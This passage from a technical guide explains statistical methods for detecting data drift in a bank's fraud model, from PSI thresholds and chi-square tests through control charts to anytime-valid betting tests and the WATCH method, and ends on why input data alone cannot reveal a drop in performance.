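All these limits assume that p and q are proportions. Entering percentages into the formula instead makes PSI a hundred times larger, though it is harmless to write the result as a percentage, as GARP does with its limits of 10% and 25%. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) entered percentages in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* when they compared the ages of US cancer patients in 2000 and 2016. They obtained 2.96 and called the difference significant by the 0.25 rule. With proportions,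 the PSI is about 0.03, well below 0.1. The patients had become older, but PSI with the usual limits wouldn't have flagged the change.

The PSI limits cause false alarms mainly when samples are small. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples from an unchanged population spread evenly over ten bands. PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 people, 0.9% of samples of 100, and practically no samples of 200. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million unchanged samples at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and none reached even the lower limit of 0.1.

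These results fit a simple approximation. When nothing has changed, the sample size times PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bands minus one. With ten bands and 50 payments, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18. This is a real problem for small subgroups, and the bank can reduce it by using fewer bands or pooling a week of payments. With 10,000 payments, the average is 0.0009, and chance pushes PSI above 0.0017 only one time in twenty. The 0.1 limit is almost 60 times that. (Minitab's documentation has this backwards when it suggests that larger samples may need higher limits because PSI tends to grow with sample size.)

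So the customary limits are too nervous for small samples, while in large ones they rarely cause false alarms but let substantial changes pass.

### The size of a change and its statistical significance

A chi-square test answers a different question: could chance alone explain the change? For each band, take the observed count O and the count E that the baseline predicts, and add up (O − E)² / E. With 10,000 payments the baseline predicts 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and the bank observes 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000:

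1,000² / 5,000 + 0 + 1,000² / 2,000 = 200 + 500 = 700

With three bands, the test has two degrees of freedom, because the first two shares determine the third. If nothing had changed, the result would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain a result of 700.

The result depends heavily on the number of payments, even when the shares are identical:

| Payments | PSI | Chi-square | Probability of a result this large by chance |
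|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.063 | 7 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 70 | below one in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 700 | about 10⁻¹⁵² |

PSI measures how large the change is. The chi-square test measures how sure the bank can be that there is one. A change can be certain and trivial, or large and doubtful. (The calculation treats the baseline as exactly known. If it is itself a sample of 10,000 payments, the result is 311 instead of 700, which is still overwhelming.)

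With enough data, even a tiny change becomes statistically significant. In another example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. The probability that chance alone would produce such a difference is 0.15%, so a strict analyst would declare the population unstable. But the PSI is only 0.0001, and few people would rebuild a model over so small a change.

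Some methods combine a threshold for the size of a shift with a significance test. *Harbormaster* reports drift if PSI is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and a significance test gives a probability below 5%. The second condition is sensible, but the first requires no test. Based on simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, it would falsely report drift for roughly one in four unchanged features with 50 records and ten bins.

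Potgieter and colleagues instead ask the bank to name the largest change it would tolerate in any band, and then test whether the data show a larger one. This is the right question in principle, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows, from 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five bands to 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty. One real portfolio of 10,000 was rated "red", the signal to rebuild the model, with a PSI of 0.0045. A bank has little reason to become so much stricter just because it gained customers. It would do better to base the tolerance on the cost of a change and keep it fixed.

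### Other ways to measure distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

KS = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. In the example, the cumulative shares go from 50/80/100% to 40/70/100%, so KS is 0.10. KS needs no bins, so it is convenient for amounts and scores. It needs values that have an order, so it makes no sense for categories such as merchant type. It is also insensitive to changes in rare values, since doubling the flagged share from 2% to 4% produces a gap of only 0.02. Dolin and colleagues recommend a related test, Anderson-Darling, when changes in rare events matter.

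The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ p · log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q · log₂(q / m)

The distance is the square root of this, about 0.106 in the example. It always lies between 0 and 1, and an empty band cannot make it infinite because m is never zero where p or q is positive. It shares most of PSI's other weaknesses, including the dependence on bins.

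Neither PSI nor Jensen-Shannon takes account of how far apart the bands are. The Wasserstein distance does. It is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which for a single quantity equals the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F_old(x) − F_new(x)| dx

With bands numbered 1 to 3, a tenth of the payments moved two bands, so W is 0.2 bands. If every payment increased by $10, W would be $10, a figure anyone at the bank can understand. But W is sensitive to extreme values. One mistyped payment of $1,000,000 among 10,000 ordinary ones adds about $100 to W.

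Du Pisanie and colleagues favour a simpler measure, the overlap, for explaining a change to managers. It is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here the overlap is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, so the distributions have 90% in common.

Analysts normally apply all of these measures to one column at a time, so they can miss a change in how columns combine. Suppose customers used to make large payments at jewellers and equally many small ones at cafés, and now make the small payments at jewellers and the large ones at cafés. The distributions of amounts and merchants have not changed, so every measure above gives zero for both columns.

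Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this kind of change. It uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, that is 1 for two identical records and approaches 0 as they become more different:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both sets come from the same distribution, two old records are on average as similar to each other as an old record is to a new one, and the result is close to zero. To judge significance, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and checks how often the result is at least as large as the original. MMD works on any records that software can turn into numbers, including text. But it depends on a good choice of kernel, it doesn't show which column changed, and it compares every pair of records, which means about 200 million pairs for 10,000 old and 10,000 new payments.

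The remaining method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst mixes equal numbers of both, trains on one half of the mix and tests on the other. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. In the score-band example, the best possible classifier using only the band would be right 55% of the time, which is clearly better than chance on 1,000 test payments but not on 100. The classifier can also pick out the records it rates most typical of the new data for a person to review. The analyst must first remove dates and serial numbers, because the classifier could use them to separate old from new perfectly even if nothing relevant had changed.

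*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) objects that such a classifier gives a yes-or-no answer without an effect size. That seems slightly harsh, since how far accuracy exceeds 50% is a rough measure of the size of the change, though a poor classifier will understate it. The paper recommends MMD for continuous data, and KS when people need to know which feature changed.

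### Failing Loudly

Rabanser and colleagues ran an early systematic comparison of these methods on high-dimensional data, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing images of one class, or making tiny changes designed to make the model misclassify them. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They then ran the detectors on samples of 10 to 10,000 images to test for any change, at a significance level of 5%.

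An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the detectors first reduced it to a few numbers. One method simply used the ten class probabilities that the model had already calculated. It ran a KS test on each and divided the significance level by ten to allow for the number of tests. The percentages show how often each method detected the change, averaged over all the alterations:

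| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own outputs worked best overall, and the bank already stores its scores. The separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. MMD was too slow for 10,000 images.

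Detection rates averaged over such different alterations can be misleading. Using the class probabilities, the method detected large changes about half the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 for small ones. Even with 10,000 images, the faintest noise went undetected in 90% of tests, though it may not have deserved an alarm. The method can also miss changes in the inputs that leave the outputs the same, because many different images lead to the same probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that model outputs are worth monitoring. But it covered image classifiers, with changes the researchers made themselves, so it is weak evidence about the detection rate a bank should expect.

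### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons have moved closer to everyday monitoring. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested KS and MMD on simulated data with ten features, all of which shifted. Both detected the change in all 50 trials, with a false alarm rate close to the chosen 1%. But a shift in every feature is an easy case, and a test that misses about one change in twenty could still succeed in all 50 trials. More usefully, the paper found that an approximate version of MMD based on random projections reached the same decisions as the exact version in all three scenarios tested, with far less computation.

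*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) runs a test more like a working monitor. It compares PSI, KS, MMD, a related kernel method and a classifier on census records, with a fixed baseline and a new batch every day for 30 days. In one condition, the daily batches come from the baseline distribution itself, so every alarm is false. In another, the test adds 5 to 20 years to people's ages and leaves the other columns unchanged. Batches range from 50 to 500 records, the range over which PSI with fixed limits goes from frequent false alarms to almost none. Each configuration runs five times, giving 150 days, which is enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from 20%, but not from 7%.

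Tests on real data would be more convincing than tests on simulated changes, but detectors can't be scored on real data when nobody knows exactly when it changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) works around this by inserting changes at known times into seven real data streams. It changes how common each class is, swaps class labels, scrambles features or filters records by their features, and makes each change either abruptly or gradually. Swapping labels produces pure concept drift, which only detectors that use the true answers can detect. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) surveys 15 detectors that use the true answers and tests them on synthetic and real streams.

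Another approach is to weight each feature by its importance to the model. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) does this with KS and Wasserstein distances, on the grounds that detectors which treat all features alike raise too many false alarms. It avoids MMD because MMD makes it harder to trace a change to a particular feature. The weighting seems reasonable for a fraud model that relies mostly on five of its 200 features, although a feature that mattered little in the past may matter more once fraudsters change their methods.

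In a 2024 benchmark of more than 2,700 experimental configurations by Lukats and colleagues, cited by Solozobov, the best detector depended on the type and speed of the change. A bank can therefore learn more from a small test on its own records than from a published ranking. It could make three copies of a normal month of snapshots, double the number of petrol-station payments in one, convert some amounts to cents in another, and leave the third unchanged. Running its chosen measures on all three would show which changes they catch at the bank's own sample sizes, and how often they raise false alarms.

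## How does a monitor tell a real change from chance?

Suppose the bank tests 100 features every day, each at the 5% significance level. When nothing has changed, a test at that level raises an alarm one time in twenty, so the bank gets about five false alarms a day. If the features are unrelated, the chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.6%. Testing a single feature daily would still produce about 18 false alarms a year.

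### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 features, each test gets a level of 0.05% instead of 5%. The chance of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, however the features are related. The bank pays for this in sensitivity. The last column shows the chance of detecting a change that moves a test result by three standard deviations:

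| Tests covered | Level per test | Alarm beyond | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, one day | 5% | 1.96 standard deviations | 85% |
| 100 features, one day | 0.05% | 3.48 | 32% |
| 100 features, every day for a year | 0.00014% | 4.83 | 3% |

A monitor that misses 97% of such changes is hardly worth running.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. The analyst sorts the 100 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.0010, the third with 0.0015 and so on. The analyst then finds the largest probability that falls below its limit and flags that feature, along with every feature that has a smaller probability. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0018 and 0.0024, and no later one falls below its limit. The procedure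 flags five features as changed, where Bonferroni would flag two.

The 5% guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related. But when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the procedure can still raise a false alarm on one such day in twenty. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods for running many monitors at once, such as SAFFRON, which allocates an error budget gradually as tests arrive.

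Checking even one quantity repeatedly makes an error more likely. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated streams with a true rate of 60% and calculated a lower bound for that rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when they calculated it once per stream. When they kept recalculating it on the same stream, up to 1,000 observations, the share of streams with at least one error quickly passed 10%.

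They also tried dividing the 10% among an unlimited number of looks, giving half to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on. With a look every 25 observations, the 40th look gets less than one ten-trillionth, and the interval no longer narrows as data accumulate. Shares that shrank more slowly did better, but still gave a looser bound than a method built for continuous use.

### Three control charts

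A control chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer sets a target for how long that takes on average. The average run length is the average number of checks before an alarm. It should be long when the process has not changed and short when there is a real change, so the designer calculates it for both cases.

In the card-fraud example, daily flags average 200 with a standard deviation of 14. A Shewhart chart of these counts has a centre line at 200 and limits three standard deviations away, at 158 and 242. A count outside the limits raises an alarm. If the counts follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of days fall outside them by chance, so a false alarm occurs on average every 1 / 0.0027 ≈ 370 days.

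If flags rise permanently to an average of 214 a day, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average, and 2.3% of days exceed it. Detecting the rise then takes an average of 1 / 0.02275 ≈ 44 days, with a 10% chance that it is still undetected after 100 days.

The chart is slow because each day is checked separately. Seven days in a row at 225 are strong evidence of a rise, but none is above the limit of 242. Engineers at Western Electric added rules to catch such patterns, including an alarm after eight consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. These rules also make false alarms more frequent. According to *What are Control Charts?*, a chapter of NIST's statistics handbook, they raise the average rate from one every 371 points to one about every 92.

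CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence instead. Each day the bank calculates

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + flags − 200 − 7)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds 70. A mirror-image sum detects falls. The allowance of 7 is half a standard deviation, and the limit of 70 is five. While flags average 200, the sum loses 7 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. Once they average 214, it gains 7 a day.

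The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, smooths the counts:

E(today) = 0.2 × flags + 0.8 × E(yesterday)

The weighted average gives today's count a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, the day before's 12.8%, and so on. It varies a third as much as the daily counts, so its limits can be much narrower. With the usual multiplier for this weighting, 2.938, the limits are 186.3 and 213.7, though they are slightly closer together during the first days.

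In these invented counts, flags have risen to an average of about 214:

| Day | Flags | CUSUM (alarm above 70) | EWMA (alarm above 213.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 12 | 203.8 |
| 2 | 205 | 10 | 204.0 |
| 3 | 226 | 29 | 208.4 |
| 4 | 211 | 33 | 208.9 |
| 5 | 198 | 24 | 206.8 |
| 6 | 232 | 49 | 211.8 |
| 7 | 209 | 51 | 211.2 |
| 8 | 221 | 65 | 213.2 |
| 9 | 203 | 61 | 211.2 |
| 10 | 217 | 71, alarm | 212.3 |
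| 11 | 220 | 84, alarm | 213.9, alarm |

The Shewhart chart raises no alarm at all, since the highest count is 232.

### False alarms against delay

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for these three charts. Converted to the bank's flags, they are:

| Daily flags | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no change) | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days |
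| 207 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 214 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 228 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 242 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a rise to 214 four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also raises fewer false alarms. NIST lists the same delays, 44 for Shewhart and 10.4 for CUSUM, but gives 930 as the delay before a CUSUM raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. That figure is for a chart that covers only rises. Covering falls as well doubles the opportunities for a false alarm, which halves the figure to 465.

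The Shewhart chart is faster only for very large changes. In the petrol-station failure, flags at petrol stations fell from 20 a day to 8, a drop of about 2.7 standard deviations. Either chart would take roughly three days to detect that. Many users run both charts.

Raising the limit makes false alarms less frequent but delays detection. NIST compares limits of four and five standard deviations for a CUSUM that detects rises. The higher limit increases the average time between false alarms from 336 days to 930, and the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation rise from 8.4 days to 10.4. The delay grows by two days because the sum climbs half a standard deviation a day and has one more standard deviation to climb. For a rise of this size, each doubling of the time between false alarms adds about 1.4 days of delay. That is usually worth accepting, unless each day of delay does a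 lot of harm.

The allowance should be half the size of the change the bank wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this gives the shortest delay for that change among charts with the same false-alarm rate. A chart tuned to a rise of 14 flags is therefore not the best one for a rise of 5, so the bank has to decide which changes matter before choosing the settings.

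After a repair, the bank may want the chart to react faster for a while in case the repair failed. To do this, it can start the CUSUM at 35 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 checks to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 checks to 430.

All these run lengths assume that the bank knows the true average and standard deviation, but it has to estimate them from past data. If its estimate of the standard deviation is 10% too low, the three-sigma limits are only 2.7 true standard deviations from the average, and false alarms come every 144 days on average instead of every 370. In one of the chapter's examples, with a baseline of 100 observations, the EWMA multiplier has to rise from 2.938 to 3.384 to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended run length.

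The three-sigma rule also works poorly for small counts. If a group of merchants averages 0.8 flags a day, the upper limit is 3.5, and the count exceeds it by chance on 0.9% of days, almost seven times the rate expected under a normal distribution. The lower limit would be negative, so a day with no flags wouldn't trigger an alert even if the model had stopped flagging anything there. The bank can pool counts over a week or a month, or replace the three-sigma limits with ones calculated for counts.

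### DDM and ADWIN

Detectors from data-stream research usually track the model's errors, so they need the true outcomes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, resembles a Shewhart chart for the running error rate. After i outcomes with error rate p, the standard error is s = √(p(1 − p) / i). DDM stores p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It signals a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and signals drift at three.

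If the bank's error rate is 1.1% after 10,000 payments, s is about 0.10 percentage points, and DDM declares drift once the running rate reaches roughly 1.3%. That rate covers everything since the last reset, so the longer the quiet period before a new problem, the more slowly the problem changes the rate. DDM also checks after every outcome without correcting for the repeated checks.

ADWIN (for "adaptive windowing"), introduced by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it discards the older part. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length.

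ADWIN's limit allows for the number of comparisons, but the basic formula detects changes in rare events only when they are very large. With 10,000 payments in each part and a common setting, the error rates would have to differ by 4.2 percentage points, although the bank's normal rate is only 1.1%. A refined version that accounts for the low variance of rare errors needs a difference of just over one point, which is still about a doubling of the error rate.

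### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Anytime-valid tests keep their false-alarm guarantee however often people look at the data. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Normally 20% of the bank's payments fall in the high-risk band. An analyst suspects that the share has risen to 30%, and starts with an imaginary $1. Each time a payment falls in the high band, her money grows by a factor of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Each time one doesn't, it shrinks by a factor of 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. If the share is still 20%, the bet is fair:

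0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1

If the share hasn't changed, she can't expect to gain, however long she plays and whenever she stops. If four of the first ten payments are in the high band, she has 1.5⁴ × 0.875⁶ ≈ $2.27, which is slight evidence of a rise. If she reaches $100, either the share has changed or something very unusual has happened by chance.

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by c to at most 1/c when nothing has changed. To see why, suppose 2% of players in a fair game turned $1 into $100 and then stopped. Those players alone would bring the average to $2 per player, but a fair game keeps it at $1. If nothing has changed, an alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, even if the analyst checks after every payment for years.

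Statisticians call the sequence of her winnings a test martingale. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and on average stays the same from one step to the next if nothing has changed. An e-value is any non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) defines an e-process as a sequence of e-values that never exceeds a test martingale, so the same alarm limit works for both. A variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure called e-BH, which Dolin and colleagues also mention, takes e-values from many monitors and works even when the monitors are related.

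If the true share is 30%, the analyst's money typically reaches $100 after about 160 payments. But the number of payments needed depends a lot on the bet. If the true share is 25%, the same bet takes about 3,800 payments, while one designed for 25% takes about 620. Practical methods therefore split the money among several bets, so that the successful ones come to make up most of the total.

A long quiet period causes another problem. While the share stays at 20%, her typical balance shrinks by about 2.5% per payment, so almost nothing is left after a day of 10,000 payments. If the share then rose to 30%, she would need about 9,300 more payments to reach $100.

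The remedy is to keep starting new bets. CUSUM works this way. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, a well-chosen bet multiplies the money each day by a factor whose logarithm is exactly the daily score minus one half. The "max(0, …)" in the formula tops the balance up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The alarm limit of five standard deviations corresponds to a balance of e⁵ dollars, or about $148. The related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure starts a new bet at every observation and adds up all the balances. Restarting weakens the guarantee, which no longer limits the bank's chance of ever raising a false alarm and only sets a minimum for the average time until one.

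A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval offers that chance only at one moment chosen in advance. The intervals in a sequence are therefore wider. One standard type extends about 3.0 standard errors each way at its narrowest, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to track a model's error rate once outcomes are known, and raise an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

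### Conformal test martingales

The analyst's bet required knowing that the normal share was 20%. Conformal test martingales need no such model of the data. They test whether the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with well-shuffled cards. For a model that predicts a number, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give each record a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error.
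2. Rank the new score among the stored ones. If two of 99 stored errors are larger than the new one, the new record's p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03, with a random number settling the exact value.
3. Bet on the p-value. If nothing has changed, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A bet on small values might multiply the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and one of 0.90 by 0.60.
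4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches the limit, such as $100.

The method works with any model, but it detects every kind of change, including harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts, one harmless and one that substantially raised the error rate, and the martingales behaved much the same in both. They also found that most runs missed a sudden shift that cut accuracy by more than 10% if it came after only 100 normal records. If the shift happened before monitoring began, the martingale could not detect it, because all the records came from the same changed distribution. As changed records accumulate among the stored ones, they can also become the standard for comparison, as they can with a rolling baseline.

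### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, present a monitoring method meant to ignore harmless changes. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. The monitor shouldn't raise an alarm if the hospital starts to see somewhat more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, but it should if patients become much older than those in the training data or if a new strain makes children unusually ill.

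WATCH does this by weighting the stored records. Suppose young adults go from 20% of patients to 40%. Each stored record of a young adult then counts twice (40% / 20%), and every other record counts 0.75 times (60% / 80%). The monitor compares a new patient's error with the errors expected for the current mix of patients. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones estimates the weights and keeps updating them.

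A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and the weighting begins when it detects a change. Together, the two martingales also help diagnose the change. If only the input martingale detects it, the change is mild and the weighting has corrected for it. If both detect it, the inputs have moved too far from the stored data. If only the main martingale detects it, the likely cause is concept drift.

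The researchers tested the first case on a survey of US medical spending, with 3,000 new records and a harmless change in the inputs after the 500th. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. WATCH raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower. In a smaller test of five runs on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did raise one when 70% of the images had the most severe change.

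For concept drift, they measured the average number of records between the change and the alarm. The comparison method is the betting-based version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking, and all three methods allow at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

| Data | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
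| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as error tracking, but the standard martingale was equally fast. WATCH's weighting prevents unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. Error tracking is slower partly because it tests only whether the intervals fail more often than before, which makes its alarms more useful.

Most of the gap disappeared with methods that restart and guarantee only an average number of records before a false alarm, here 20,000. WATCH then took 102.1, 155.6 and 142.8 records to detect the change, against 111.3, 154.3 and 192.9 for error tracking. It was clearly faster only on the third dataset, superconductors.

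The bank processes even 800 payments in less than two hours. The main martingale needs true outcomes, which take 60 days to arrive, so the choice between these methods would hardly affect how soon the bank learned of a problem. The choice matters much more in a hospital with five cases a day. The run length should also be converted from records to time, because 20,000 records are only two days of card payments. A bank that tested every payment and wanted one false alarm a year would need a run length of 3.65 million records.

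### Seasons, bursts and feedback

"Anytime-valid" means that people can look as often as they like. It doesn't remove the other assumptions, and card payments violate most of them.

Seasonal patterns are the most obvious violation of the assumption that the baseline stays constant. Suppose flags average 230 on Saturdays and 195 on other days. The overall average is still 200, but the count exceeds the Shewhart limit of 242 on 21% of Saturdays, which causes a false alarm about every five weeks. Betting tests have the same problem. If 22% of Saturday's payments fall in the high-risk band instead of 20%, a bet tuned to that difference reaches $100 after about 3,800 payments, before the day is half over. The alarm correctly detects that Saturdays are different, but the bank already knew that. Dolin and colleagues give flu as an example of label shift, and it could set off a hospital's monitor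 every winter in the same way. The usual solution is to chart the difference between each day's count and the count expected for that weekday and season.

Related records are harder to notice. A thief with a stolen card may make several purchases within an hour. If flags come in bursts of four, a daily average of 200 represents only 50 separate events, and the standard deviation is 28, not 14. Three-sigma limits calculated from 14 are then only 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and a day falls outside them by chance about once a week. The bank can avoid this mistake by calculating the standard deviation from past daily counts instead of taking the square root of the average.

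Results from nearby days can also be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days and halves with each additional day, the standard deviation of a long-run average is about 1.7 times what it would be if the days were independent. A three-sigma limit that assumes independence then has a false-alarm rate of about 8% instead of 0.27%. CUSUM and EWMA are vulnerable to this because they combine evidence across days. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a confidence sequence that allows the model's error rate to drift over time, but it still assumes that individual records are independent.

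Feedback arises when the system's decisions affect the data it receives later, and it can break a condition in the theory behind WATCH. The theory allows new records to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. If the bank blocks a card after three flags in a row, later payments depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition to their main theorem in a later version, after finding a counterexample with three observations. Their experiments are unaffected. WATCH's guarantee also assumes that its estimated weights are correct, so bad estimates from the classifier can cause an alarm.

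*E-valuator* handles a similar estimation problem by adjusting the alarm limit. It applies a betting test to the steps of an AI agent. Because the bet is learned from examples, the limit from Ville's inequality no longer applies exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore run the test on a separate set of successful runs, record the highest value in each, and choose a limit that few of those runs would have exceeded. They need at least 59 successful runs to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The adjusted limit protects against a badly estimated bet, but it assumes that future successful runs will resemble the ones used to choose it.

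Reacting to false alarms can make results more variable. If the bank changed its flagging threshold every day to cancel out the previous day's chance deviation from 200 flags, the standard deviation of daily flags would rise from 14 to about 20. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming called such unnecessary adjustments "tampering".

The bank can measure the combined effect of these violations by running the monitor on a year of stored records with no known problems. A Shewhart chart should raise about one alarm. If it raises eight, the bank needs to widen the limits or account for the weekly pattern, and then check again how long the adjusted chart takes to detect a rise to 214.

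## What can be known before the true outcomes arrive?

For the first 60 days, the bank can't plot its model's error rate on a control chart because it doesn't yet know which payments were fraudulent. It has only the payments and the model's scores. It can use these to detect within hours that something has changed, but to judge whether the model has become worse, it has to make an assumption that the payments can't confirm.

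### Two separate hypotheses

Dolin and colleagues express the two questions as separate tests. The first asks whether new data come from the same distribution p as the old:

H₀: p(new) = p(old), against H₁: p(new) ≠ p(old)

The second compares a performance measure M, such as accuracy or recall, and allows a tolerance τ:

H₀: M(old) − M(new) ≤ τ, against H₁: M(old) − M(new) > τ

H₀ is the hypothesis we keep until the evidence against it is strong enough. If the bank's recall is normally 80% and it can tolerate a drop of five percentage points, it rejects the second H₀ only when the outcomes show convincingly that recall is below 75%. Someone has to choose that tolerance, and for a hospital, Dolin and colleagues want it to reflect what counts as a clinically meaningful decline.

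A variant of the second test uses a fixed minimum, such as a recall of at least 70%. It can catch a gradual decline that a series of new baselines would hide.

Another test is for changes in where errors occur. If the model starts missing 12 frauds a day at petrol stations but catches 12 more elsewhere, recall stays at 80%. Comparing the joint distribution of inputs and whether decisions were correct over time can reveal this change.

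Only the first test works without true outcomes. Dolin and colleagues propose saving labels by testing performance only after a test of the data finds a change. That order makes sense if the data tests include their test for concept drift, which itself needs outcomes. A bank that tested only its inputs could miss concept drift and skip the performance test when it was most needed.

### A harmless shift and a harmful one

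The table compares a normal day at the bank with two invented changes:

| | Normal day | New student card | Thieves adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments under $20 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| PSI for payment size | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Flagged payments that are fraud | 60% | not needed here | 30% |
| Error rate | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The student card brings in many small payments, so 80% of payments are now under $20. The model gets 0.9% of these wrong and 1.3% of larger ones, so its overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 1.3% = 0.98%. The population stability index is far above 0.25, the customary threshold for rebuilding the model, even though the error rate has fallen.

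In the last column, 60 of the frauds that the model used to catch now look like ordinary purchases, and 60 genuine purchases look the way those frauds did. The model still flags 200 payments, but only 60 are fraudulent, and it misses 90 frauds instead of 30. Recall has halved to 40%, although the distributions of inputs and scores have not changed.

Such a perfect match is artificial, but a near match is easy to imagine because only 1.5% of payments are fraudulent. Supermarkets normally account for 10% of payments. If 60 frauds a day move there, that share rises to 10.6% and PSI is 0.0004.

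More realistically, no genuine purchases would replace the suspicious ones, and flags would fall from 200 to 140. The bank's control chart would raise an alarm, since its lower limit is 158, but the bank couldn't tell whether fraud had fallen or the model was missing more of it. If half the thieves had given up, the model would catch 60 of the remaining 75 frauds, a recall of 80%, and the usual 80 false positives would bring the total to 140 flags. If every thief were still active but 60 frauds had moved to purchases that look genuine, there would also be 140 flags, but recall would be 40%.

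### Why inputs alone can't settle the question

A monitor without outcomes can only use the inputs and what the model computes from them, such as its scores, its confidence and the number of flags. Suppose thieves adapt and the model's recall halves, but the distribution of inputs stays the same. If the model hasn't changed, the monitor's results will have the same distribution as on a normal day. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days will therefore also raise an alarm on 1% of the days when recall has halved. More input data or a better algorithm won't change that.

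Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make the same argument about estimates in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. When the inputs are identical, the estimated change in performance should be zero, but the true change could be arbitrarily large.

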